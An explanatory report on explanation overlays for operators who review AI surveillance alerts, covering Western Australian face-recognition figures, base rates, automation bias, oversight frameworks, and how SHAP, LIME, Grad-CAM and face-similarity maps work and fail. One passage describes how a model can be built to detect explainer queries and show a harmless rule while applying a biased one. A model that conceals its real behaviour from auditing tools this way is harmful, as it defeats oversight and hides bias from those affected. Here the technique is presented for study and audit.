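# Explanation dashboards for operators who review AI surveillance alerts

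## How alerts reach an operator and what an override is

Explanation dashboards are screens that show a human reviewer why an AI system flagged a person, an event or a transaction. Organisations use AI surveillance to search camera footage for faces on a watchlist, weapons or unusual behaviour, and to search payments and network traffic for signs of fraud or intrusion. Many of these systems send each case they flag, called an alert, to an operator, who reviews it and decides whether to act. Fraud and computer security desks call this person an analyst.

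Some dashboards add an explanation overlay to the alert. It may be a bar chart of the features that raised the score, often calculated with a method called SHAP, a heat map over the image, or a counterfactual, which describes a small change that would have cleared the case. The overlay is meant to help operators catch more of the system's mistakes and override them, which means setting aside the system's output for a single case. Lawmakers also rely on overrides. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. How much an operator can override in practice depends on the overlay and on where the operator's review falls between the sensor and the action.

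### The path of one alert

Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the public page for a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026, describes the first steps by which an alert reaches an operator. A camera on or near a marked police vehicle films a public place. Software detects each face, turns it into a biometric template (a numerical description of the features) and compares the template with those of people on an alert list. The list includes people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences and missing persons. The comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert only if the score meets a threshold the police set in advance. Otherwise, the system pixelates the face on the operator's screen and deletes the data immediately.

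The threshold therefore limits the override before any operator is involved. An operator can reject an alert, but a listed person whose score falls below the threshold appears on the screen only as a blur. No one can later count the people the cameras missed, because the data no longer exist.

When an alert appears, the reviewing officers consider how similar the two images look, the similarity score, and technical and environmental factors. Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires both a trained operator and an engagement officer, who deals with the person on the street, to confirm the alert before anyone acts. The force also states that an alert is "not, by itself, grounds to arrest". Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) divides the remaining work between supervisors and technical staff. Across the three documents, each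 party sees different information and has different controls.

| Party | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising officer (superintendent or above) | The case for a deployment, its impact assessments, later its report | Whether and where it goes ahead, and which categories of people go on the list |
| Technical staff | The system's configuration | The settings |
| Operator | Live feeds, and each alert with its images and score | Whether an alert goes forward |
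| Engagement officer | The alert and the person in front of them | Whether to approach, question or take further action |
| Person flagged | Signs at the site and the officer's questions | Their answers, and a complaint afterwards |

Only technical staff can configure the system, so an operator who sees a run of bad alerts cannot raise the alert threshold.

Fraud alerts reach an operator through much the same chain, with a payment in place of the face and a risk score in place of the similarity score. The operator's task depends on the type of alert. In face recognition, the operator can compare the face with a reference photograph without knowing how the software works. An operator who reviews an alert about behaviour has no reference image and has to judge what somebody in a short clip is doing.

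### Two interfaces for video operators

*Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second sort, built at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte to find unusual behaviour in CCTV footage. The software uploads a 5- to 10-second clip of each suspected anomaly. The upload triggers a notification to users and creates a database record with the clip's address, an identifier and a field for a label. The user watches the clip and answers a yes/no prompt. The software stores the answer as +1 or −1 and removes the clip from everyone else's queue, because the developers found one label per event sufficient. The labels then go back to the model as training data.

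One tap both closes the case and adjusts the model. A mistaken "no" would clear a real incident, hide it from colleagues who might have disagreed, and make the model more likely to ignore similar incidents later. The prompt has no space for reasons, so an operator cannot record that the software was right about the movement but wrong about what it meant. A general diagram in the same paper shows users confirming, correcting and commenting, but the interface the paper describes accepts only yes or no.

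The model first labels each video frame as normal or anomalous. In practice, this produces many false positives, so the developers smooth the labels. They arrange them in rows of three and slide a window over three rows at a time. If more than half of the nine labels in the window are anomalous, they mark the whole middle row as anomalous. They then merge each unbroken stretch of anomalous frames into a single event.

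On a shoplifting test set with 40 real events, this procedure produced 41 alerts, of which 30 were right and 11 were false. A detection counted as right if it overlapped the real event for more than half of the total time the two covered. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.731, and recall, the share of real events that raise an alert, was 0.750. An operator could dismiss the 11 false alerts, but the 10 missed events would never have reached the queue. Mafi and colleagues also define measures for response time, the burden of adopting the system, and trust, but they report figures only for detection, so the effect of an operator's labels on later alerts remains unmeasured.

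The team paired this system with focus groups and interviews at universities, police agencies, detention facilities and shops, and drew 269 statements from them. Participants worried that the software would classify normal behaviour as abnormal, and linked false alarms to legal and organisational trouble. They wanted systems to support human judgement. They also wanted to know how alerts arise, but mostly did not ask for more control over the system. They thought core configuration should stay with designated people while regular users interpret and review the output, which is close to the division of labour in Western Australia.

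*Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) presents DAART, an older prototype that gave its operators more information. Decisive Analytics Corporation developed it for military installations where nobody can define normal activity in advance. DAART uses a neural network that compresses each video frame into a short code, rebuilds the frame from the code, and compresses the rebuilt frame again. Because the network trains only on normal footage, it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large distance between the two codes marks an anomaly. DAART also scores the "strangeness" of each new reading against a running baseline of normal activity, and can combine these scores across cameras, microphones and other sensors.

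The operator receives a clip, a timestamp and a chart showing the strangeness score alongside earlier readings. They can mark the alert "Not a threat" or assign it a threat class. They can also change the threshold above which DAART raises alerts, though the Charlotte participants wanted to reserve this control for designated staff.

The chart shows how unusual the event was, but not what was unusual about it. Smith-Renner and colleagues proposed adding a box around the part of the image most responsible for the score. Next to it, the operator would see a normal example, either the most similar ordinary footage on record or a synthetic version of the same scene without its anomalous elements. Their mock-up also showed a confidence of 99.71% in the anomaly, the class "smoke bomb", and the alternatives "fire" and "fog". These displays remained proposals, and the paper describes a planned user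 study but has no results. Citing earlier work, they advised showing confidence only when it is high, because low figures damage trust. That advice is somewhat doubtful, since an operator would want to see a low figure before an override.

### Base rates, precision and overreliance

How often an operator should override alerts depends on how often the alerts are wrong, which is easy to misread in the Western Australian figures. Over 100 deployments, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect by the force's own count. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of all scanned faces that produced an incorrect alert. That is a valid measure of how likely one scan of a passer-by is to produce a false alert, but an operator judging the alert on the screen needs the share of alerts that were incorrect, which is 3.1%. An opinion piece, Eurasia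 Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, pointed out the same gap in the interim figures, in which eight of 209 alerts were incorrect (3.8%) from more than 905,000 faces scanned (about 0.0009%).

The two numbers lie so far apart because of the base rate, the share of all cases examined that really are what the system is looking for. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall, and *f* for the share of unlisted faces that wrongly raise an alert. Then

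precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In Western Australia, the 283 correct alerts came to roughly one per 4,900 faces. If the same cameras, with the same *r* and *f*, scanned an equally large crowd in which listed people were a hundred times rarer, they would raise about three correct alerts and still about nine false ones. Precision would fall from 97% to about 24%, although the error rate per face would hardly change.

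British Transport Police came close to this in London. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert. That alert was false, even though the error rate per face was less than half of Western Australia's. One alert is too few to judge long-run precision, but the pattern held. In *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, puts the total by July at more than half a million faces, still with one false match and no arrests. He attributes the low number of alerts in Western Australia more to the watchlist than to the technology. His reading fits the variation within that trial, where the cameras raised one alert for every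 14,900 faces at the Perth Royal Show and one for every 4,200 elsewhere.

This also limits how well the Charlotte result applies to a shop, because whoever builds a test set chooses how many incidents it contains. In a store where theft is rarer than in the test footage, more than 11 in 41 of the same model's alerts would be false.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants a different measure, arguing that the true error rate will emerge only after the 122 people arrested have been to court (Infobae, *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122*, 2026, citing the Guardian). Convictions would help to show whether the arrests were justified, but they are a poor measure of recognition because a court can acquit someone the software identified correctly.

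High precision makes bad review hard to detect. An operator who confirmed all 292 alerts without looking at them would have been right 283 times, or 97% of the time. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, so only the 9 wrong alerts can reveal it. Automation bias is the tendency that leads to overreliance, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains why good systems encourage it. When a system rarely fails, it is rational for operators to turn their attention to other tasks, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Operators can also rely on a system too little. Those who face many false alerts tire of them, and some people override correct outputs.

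The nine wrong alerts in Western Australia are more informative than the other 283. According to Infobae, police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers questioned the person in each of the nine cases and arrested none of them. If those nine were the only false alerts, operators stopped none of them before an officer approached someone. This does not prove overreliance, because the force's procedure has officers engage the person to verify the alert, and a lookalike who passes a high threshold may well deceive a careful operator. The force has not published how many alerts operators dismissed on screen, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first of the two human checks had any effect.

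Western Australia Police Force committed to checking for over-reliance and automation bias in its reviews of the deployments. There were nine false alerts across 100 deployments, so at least 91 of those reviews had no false alert to examine.

### Dismissing an alert, contesting the system, challenging a decision

When an operator dismisses an alert, the decision affects only that case. The model, the threshold and the alert list stay the same, so the same passer-by may trigger the same false match the next morning.

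An operator contests the system by challenging its output with reasons that someone with power over the decision or the system must answer. For example, an operator might report that low sun on one camera keeps producing false matches, and ask for a new camera angle or a higher threshold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns this work to a separate layer of oversight. In its framework, real-time oversight halts or overrides single outputs. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An operator who finds a risk they cannot deal with alone can flag it to another layer. In Western Australia the obvious channel is the post-deployment report, which covers false alerts and goes to the authorising officer.

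In the Charlotte system, the distinction between dismissing an alert and contesting it is unclear. The system's −1 labels reach the model, so an operator's answers can change future alerts, but the labels don't include reasons and nobody has to reply to them. Mafi and colleagues write that the quality of the experience depends on whether this influence "feels meaningful" to users. Showing that users actually have this influence requires evidence that the model changed in the direction the operator intended. A DAART operator can change the system directly by moving the threshold, without persuading anybody.

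The person who was flagged can also challenge the alert, and often has the best evidence because they know who they are. They do not see the score, and an overlay on the operator's screen helps them only if somebody tells them what it shows. In Western Australia, nobody who walks through the recognition zone can opt out, but people who believe the system has harmed them can use a complaint and review process. However, Western Australia Police Force believes that an exemption in the state's privacy statute applies to the principle on access and correction, which would otherwise help them see and amend the information police hold. Blanch said that none of the nine people complained. Some may have been satisfied with the conversation, while others may not have thought a complaint worthwhile.

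### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions for a person to reduce the risks of a system they oversee. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The person must first have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts. For example, a button that halts an entire production line gives the person causal power even if they are reluctant to press it.

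An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation to act well. They need to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do, but they can be unsure of much else.

Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Someone who is indifferent or has a conflicting goal fails this condition, even with all the necessary controls and information.

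On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. It also follows that an operator who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a wrongful stop is not morally responsible for it, even if the log shows that they pressed "confirm".

Explanation overlays affect epistemic access, the only condition under which Sterz and colleagues list explanation methods. Several of the obstacles they describe would remain even if the explanation were perfect. An operator with only seconds to respond may not have time to read it or, in an extreme case, even to press the button. An operator who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they can't write a good justification for overriding it. Role conflict can also interfere with oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who also has to check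 the hiring software for fairness. A store guard who has to catch thieves and also judge whether theft alerts are fair would be in a similar position.

Gaube and colleagues cover much of the same ground with five preconditions. They divide the knowledge side more finely, which helps in assessing overlays, by asking whether information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A heat map can make information available that the overseer still misses or misreads. On the power side, they ask whether the overseer is able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and whether the intervention is feasible at that moment, given its effort, cost and urgency. Willingness corresponds roughly to fitting intentions. Self-control is not a separate precondition and appears mainly in remarks on attention and vigilance. They also caution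 that explainability and transparency do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention, and warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

The two accounts agree, but this is weaker support than agreement between independent accounts would be, because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both and the later framework explicitly builds on the earlier one. Both accounts are conceptual, and Gaube and colleagues tried out their template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but not in surveillance. The conditions still apply readily to an alert queue. For any wrong alert, one can ask whether the operator could have stopped what followed, had enough information to see the mistake, was in a state to act on it, and had reason to want to.

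Sterz and colleagues, however, judge effectiveness by whether the operator meets the four conditions, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An operator in the Charlotte test could have met all four conditions on each of the 41 alerts and would still not have seen the 10 events that the software missed.

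## What attribution overlays calculate and what they leave out

Many explanation overlays divide an alert's score among the inputs that produced it and show the result, called an attribution, as a bar chart or heat map. Every attribution averages some information away, and an operator who doesn't know what is missing can misread the overlay.

### Dividing a score between two features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game. In SHAP the players are the features of a case, and the gain is the rise in the model's score. The attribution of feature *i* is

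*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*n* is the number of features, and *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*. The sum (Σ) runs over every such set, including the empty one. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it has only those features. *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added, so the right-hand bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the score. The exclamation mark means a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number (0! counts as 1). The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features arrive one at a time in random order. The attribution is therefore the average amount that *i* adds to the score over all possible orders.

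Take an invented building-security system that scores each use of a door and raises an alert at 0.35 or above.

| After-hours entry | Unfamiliar door | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

Somebody opens an unfamiliar door after hours, and the system raises an alert with a score of 0.80, up from a baseline of 0.10. The two features, the after-hours entry and the unfamiliar door, can be added in either order. If the after-hours entry comes first, it adds 0.10 and the door then adds 0.60. If the door comes first, it adds 0.20 and the after-hours entry then adds 0.50. The averages are 0.30 for the after-hours entry and 0.40 for the door, which sum to the full rise of 0.70.

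The bars are correct, but they don't show the main reason for the alert, which is the combination of the two features. On their own, the features raise the score by 0.10 and 0.20. Together they add another 0.40, more than half of the total rise, which the formula splits equally between the two bars.

A different model could produce the same bars without any interaction. Suppose it gave 0.40 for an after-hours entry alone, 0.50 for an unfamiliar door alone and, like the original model, 0.10 for neither and 0.80 for both. Its attributions would also be 0.30 and 0.40. Suppose the operator knows that the person moved to a new office yesterday, so the door is no longer unfamiliar. Subtracting the door's bar from the score gives 0.40, still above the threshold. The model without an interaction would give that same score, but the original model would give 0.20 and the alert would clear.

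Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a score among features that has three properties. The attributions and the starting value must add up to the score (local accuracy), and a feature missing from the case must receive zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall (consistency). The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of drawing one bar per feature, but such a display can still be inadequate because an interaction between features belongs to no single feature.

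### Absent features and background data

In the door example, "absent" means "no". Most real features can't be absent in this way, since every payment has an amount and every clip has a level of brightness. Most models also can't produce a score with inputs missing, so SHAP uses an average score instead. Lundberg and Lee define this as the model's average score over cases that share the known feature values. They also allow a simplification that treats features as independent. The software then keeps the known values and fills in the rest from other cases, which can create cases that never occur, such as a 3 a.m. entry through a door that locks at midnight.

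The two averages can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model uses only the door, but people who enter after hours mostly use unfamiliar doors. Averaging over real after-hours cases gives the time a positive bar, because unfamiliar doors are more likely after hours. Averaging under the independence assumption gives the time zero. An operator who took the positive bar as proof that the model used the time would be wrong, although night workers would trigger more alerts. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which average to use, because it applies only after someone has decided what an absent feature means.

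Whoever sets up the overlay must also choose the background data, the cases used to calculate the averages. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its background average. For example, with a weight of 0.001 per dollar, the amount of a $500 payment gets +0.40 if the background contains normal payments averaging $100, and −0.20 if it contains fraudulent payments averaging $700. Both numbers are correct because $500 is high for a normal payment and low for a fraudulent one, so an operator needs to know which background the overlay uses.

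*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) tested how the choice of comparison data affects an explanation, using a public set of card payments, 3.49% of them fraudulent. The researchers used 24 of the 433 features and explained one fraudulent transaction twice, first against only normal payments and then against only fraudulent ones. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree. They changed more for random forests, gradient boosting (a model that adds up many small decision trees) and a neural network. A single transaction cannot show how often analysts would encounter this problem. It can also affect camera alerts. If an overlay compared night-time clips with daytime footage, darkness might appear among the reasons for every alert.

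### Computing time on a live desk

With 24 features there are 16,777,216 possible sets, so software rarely computes the formula directly. Sampling methods query the model on only some of the sets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's versions, switches features on and off in different combinations, records the scores and fits a weighted linear regression to them. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values. This works with any model, but the estimates contain sampling error, and reducing it takes more queries.

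LIME, an earlier method, also fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the case. It gives more weight to copies close to the original and penalises complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee show that because LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, its coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values and may not add up to the score.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling when the model consists of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm follows all the sets of features down each tree at once and tracks what proportion reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced *D*² to *D*.

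TreeSHAP offers two ways to handle absent features, and its values are exact only for the one chosen. The first uses the proportions in which training cases split at each branch, and the second uses a separate reference dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two methods give different attributions whenever features are correlated. Two dashboards could therefore show different bars for the same alert, even if both sets of values are exact.

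Psychoula and colleagues timed general-purpose SHAP and LIME on one server. The table gives the seconds they needed to explain one transaction.

| Model | SHAP, 600 background cases | SHAP, 4,000 background cases | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.78 | 26.38 | 4.43 |
| Neural network | 6.34 | 33.78 | 4.44 |
| Random forest | 22.66 | 221.74 | 4.55 |
| Gradient boosting | 119.98 | 241.80 | 5.19 |

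They recommended SHAP with 600 background cases, partly because its running time was close to LIME's. The times were close for logistic regression, but with gradient boosting SHAP took 23 times as long as LIME. At two minutes per explanation, a server that handles one at a time can cover 30 alerts an hour. A busier desk would have to buy more hardware, explain only some alerts, accept a rougher estimate or use TreeSHAP, which the timings do not include. Newer machines will be faster, but an overlay still has to appear before the operator closes the case.

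### Heat maps over images

Even a small face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 pixels, far too many for the Shapley formula. SHAP's image version therefore hides groups of pixels together. Grad-CAM instead uses the inside of a convolutional neural network, a model that passes an image through layers of small filters. To explain why a network classified a frame as, say, "weapon", the software takes these steps:

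1. It runs the frame through the network and saves the output of the last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs.
2. It calculates the gradient of the "weapon" score for every cell of every grid, which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients within each grid, so that each grid has a single weight.
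4. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
5. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the result to the size of the frame and lays it over the picture as colours.

The map is coarse because it is calculated from coarse grids. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a standard face network whose last grids measure 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. An operator also can't tell from a red patch over someone's hand whether the network responded to the object, the grip or the colour of a sleeve. The last step removes the areas that lowered the score, which an operator who doubts an alert would want to see.

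A heat map can look sensible without depending on the model. One that always coloured the middle of the picture would look plausible on most portraits. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. A faithful map should then change markedly, because the network no longer recognises anything. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those of Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper-looking variant, hardly did. A method that fails this test is unfit for an operator's screen. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the trained model, but they may still mislead.

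### Why a face match needs a map of similarity

Grad-CAM explains the score of one class for one image, but a face alert depends on two images and has no class for "this person". The similarity score is typically the cosine similarity of the two faces' templates, which are lists of numbers. It is high when the templates point in nearly the same direction. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, argue that the regions most important for describing each face separately need not be the regions where the two faces resemble each other. They therefore call for a map of similar regions when the system declares a match, and of dissimilar regions when it does not. A watchlist requires a search through many reference photographs, and for such searches they produce maps for the closest candidates, five in their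 demonstrations.

CorrRISE, a method by Lu and colleagues, covers one face with ten black squares in random places, compares it with the uncovered second face and repeats this 1,000 times. For each pixel, it then calculates the correlation between the pixel being visible and the similarity score. A positive correlation marks the pixel as similar and a negative one as dissimilar. CorrRISE covers only one face at a time because the system might mistakenly match two covered faces. The method passed a sanity check like Adebayo's, since its maps became meaningless when they randomised the network.

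Researchers compared attribution methods by removing pixels in each map's order of importance and measuring how quickly recognition accuracy fell. A lower score means the map was better at finding pixels the system needed. On a standard set of face pairs, CorrRISE scored 23.37%, xFace 25.54%, and an adapted Grad-CAM 50.00%. These results support the case for maps designed for face pairs.

The order was reversed for dissimilar regions, where CorrRISE scored 79.64%, the worst of four methods, and the best method scored 44.99%. CorrRISE also came last on the other two datasets. This weakness matters when an operator is deciding whether to override a match, because dissimilar regions are the evidence against it. Lu and colleagues also show two cases in which the system wrongly matched very similar faces. The maps marked the nose and mouth as similar, which an operator could already see, and showed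 no significant dissimilar region. The similarity values were lower than for a true match, but an operator reviewing a false alert has no true match to compare them with.

Methods that hide parts of a face are also slow. Ozturk and colleagues report that xFace needs 2,260 forward passes (complete runs of the network) to make one map, which took 61 seconds per pair of images on an ordinary processor. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover about 85 metres. A graphics processor would shorten the delay, but a busy street produces more than one alert to explain.

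Their own model, RRFNet, builds the explanation into the comparison. One version cuts each face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, describes each patch separately and averages the descriptions. If **a**ᵢ and **b**ⱼ are the descriptions of patch *i* in the first image and patch *j* in the second, then

similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ (**a**ᵢ · **b**ⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ **a**ᵢ‖ × ‖Σⱼ **b**ⱼ‖)

The dot multiplies two descriptions number by number and adds the results, and the double bars measure a description's length. The total similarity is thus a sum of 1,089 contributions, one for each pair of patches, and the software calculates them all in computing the score. The whole calculation took 0.29 seconds on the same kind of processor. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was between 94.99% and 95.20%, depending on the training, against 95.09% for a conventional model with the same kind of network. With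 larger patches, average accuracy reached 95.69%. These benchmarks use prepared pairs of photographs, so accuracy on street cameras may differ.

RRFNet shows exactly how much each pair of patches contributed, but it still describes each patch with a list of 512 numbers that no operator can read. A heat map on one face also doesn't show which part of the other face each patch matched. In true pairs that combined a front view with a side view, a patch's closest match was in the same position only 20.3% of the time. The door example had the same problem, because the display gives each part a separate share of a contribution that two parts make together.

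### Formal objections and replies

An operator who sees a large bar may assume that changing that feature would change the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP, this inference can be no better than a guess. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score in the background data. Linearity requires that, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

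Suppose a model's only feature is the time of entry. It gives a score of 0.80 at 2 a.m., and its average score over all entries is 0.10. Completeness requires the bars to add up to the difference between the score and the average, so the single bar must be 0.70. The bar is 0.70 whether the score is rising or falling at 2 a.m., because it depends only on the score at that time and the average, not on how the score changes around 2 a.m.

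The general proof uses the same freedom. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both by adjusting its scores far from the case. No test of that behaviour based only on the attribution can therefore guarantee a better balance of errors than guessing. The proof applies to models flexible enough to allow such adjustments, including most neural networks. The attribution methods do work for linear models, which lack that flexibility.

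To check whether the worst case was common, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature. Predictions made with SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

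The image result is weak evidence about heat maps, because the experiment treated single pixels as features and operators look at whole regions. The results on tables are closer to a fraud desk's work, and one of the five covered credit approval. SHAP still correctly divides the gap between this score and the background average, but the evidence counts against using its bars to predict what would have cleared the alert. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead. A full check of ten features can take roughly 20,000 queries, but a specific question may take only one. In the door example, scoring the same entry with a familiar door gives a score of 0.20.

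Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the output. One of their examples is equivalent to a system that raises an alert when a visitor has no escort and exactly one of three sensors fires. If an unescorted visitor sets off no sensors, the system raises no alert. An escort would not have changed that, so the escort feature is irrelevant. Yet it receives the largest Shapley value, 0.172, against −0.120 for each sensor, because the formula also averages over situations in which a sensor does fire.

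They then checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features, apart from the two that never change. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. That figure overstates how often an operator would meet the problem, because a function counts if any one of its 16 cases shows it. By their counts, it happened in 10.0% of individual cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16%. The calculation also treats all combinations of features as equally likely, which they would not be in a real building or bank. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to any number of features, but it proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

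One reply to this objection is that a single value can't show a feature's overall importance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that a function can be zero at one point and still depend on its input, so anyone who wants to measure overall importance should look at how the feature's Shapley value varies across all cases. This helps developers but not operators, who see one alert at a time.

Other researchers have kept the Shapley formula but changed its input function, *v*. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the misleading values to this function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the average score with a test of whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) states the aim of the correction, which is that irrelevant features and no others should receive a value of zero. The new functions are at least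 as hard to compute as the original.

The correction would not help with the door alert. In the original model, an alert at the 0.35 threshold requires both features, so each gets 0.5. In the model without an interaction, either feature alone is enough, and each again gets 0.5. The corrected bars are the same for both models, even though an operator who knows that the door is familiar should dismiss the alert only in the original model.

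Correlated features cause a further problem when an organisation retrains its model. If two features carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may depend mainly on the first and the next version on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in that case no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable between models and complete at once. An analyst used to seeing certain bars for one kind of fraud could find their order changed after an update, even though the alerts stay the same. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives another impossibility result from a single group of correlated features and proposes attributions for groups instead. A shared bar for the two door features would at least avoid showing an arbitrary division between them.

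Different methods can also disagree about the same model, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper. Psychoula and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP produced similar top features for a payment but ranked them differently. They treated the overall weights of a logistic regression as the truth, and found that seven of LIME's top ten features matched its top features, as did eight of SHAP's. This is a weak benchmark because a feature can matter overall but not for a particular payment, or in one model but not in another. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but it still lets an organisation choose the overlay that makes its system look most reasonable.

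Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), showed that a model's owner can hide a bias on purpose. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that detect the difference and apply a biased rule to real people but a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the explanation displays the harmless features. This requires fraud, so it is a greater concern for buyers and auditors than for an operator looking for honest mistakes. An auditor could still find the bias by comparing alerts across groups, because the biased rule still applies to real people.

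### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues support her position in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They argue that if an explanation matched everything a black box computes, the black box would already be interpretable, and that any explanation that falls short is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

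The dilemma is too strict for attributions. The bars in the door example are incomplete but exact, and an operator who knows that they average over an interaction can use them safely. Afroogh and colleagues have a better case for their alternative, in which qualified experts check outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. At an alert desk, that could mean phoning the cardholder or checking the night-shift rota, neither of which requires knowledge of the model.

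An interpretable model can be less accurate. On the card payments, Psychoula and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Gradient boosting reached 0.789, a decision tree 0.752 and logistic regression 0.553. If the tree were small enough to read, it could replace gradient boosting with little loss in F1. RRFNet suggests that interpretable face comparison may not have to be less accurate, though an operator can interpret only how the model adds up patches.

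A model that adds up separate terms for features and pairs of features would solve the door problem. Its screen could show a starting score of 0.10, then add 0.10 for the after-hours entry, 0.20 for the door and 0.40 for the combination. The operator would see that most of the increase came from the two features occurring together.

### Why the score is high and whether the alert is true

An attribution overlay explains only why the score is high, but the operator has to decide whether the alert is true. The software calculates the attributions from the model, the background data and the case, so they contain no new evidence about the person. If a thief and a new cleaner open the same door at the same hour, and the record contains nothing else, their scores and attributions will be identical.

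The explanation helps when it directs operators to something they can check or already know, such as that the door's clock is wrong or that the person started a night shift this week. It also helps when it shows that the model responded to something irrelevant, such as a hat in a face comparison or a watermark in a picture. In each case the operator supplies the missing fact, and the overlay saves them from searching for it. Trials need to test whether operators notice and use this information.

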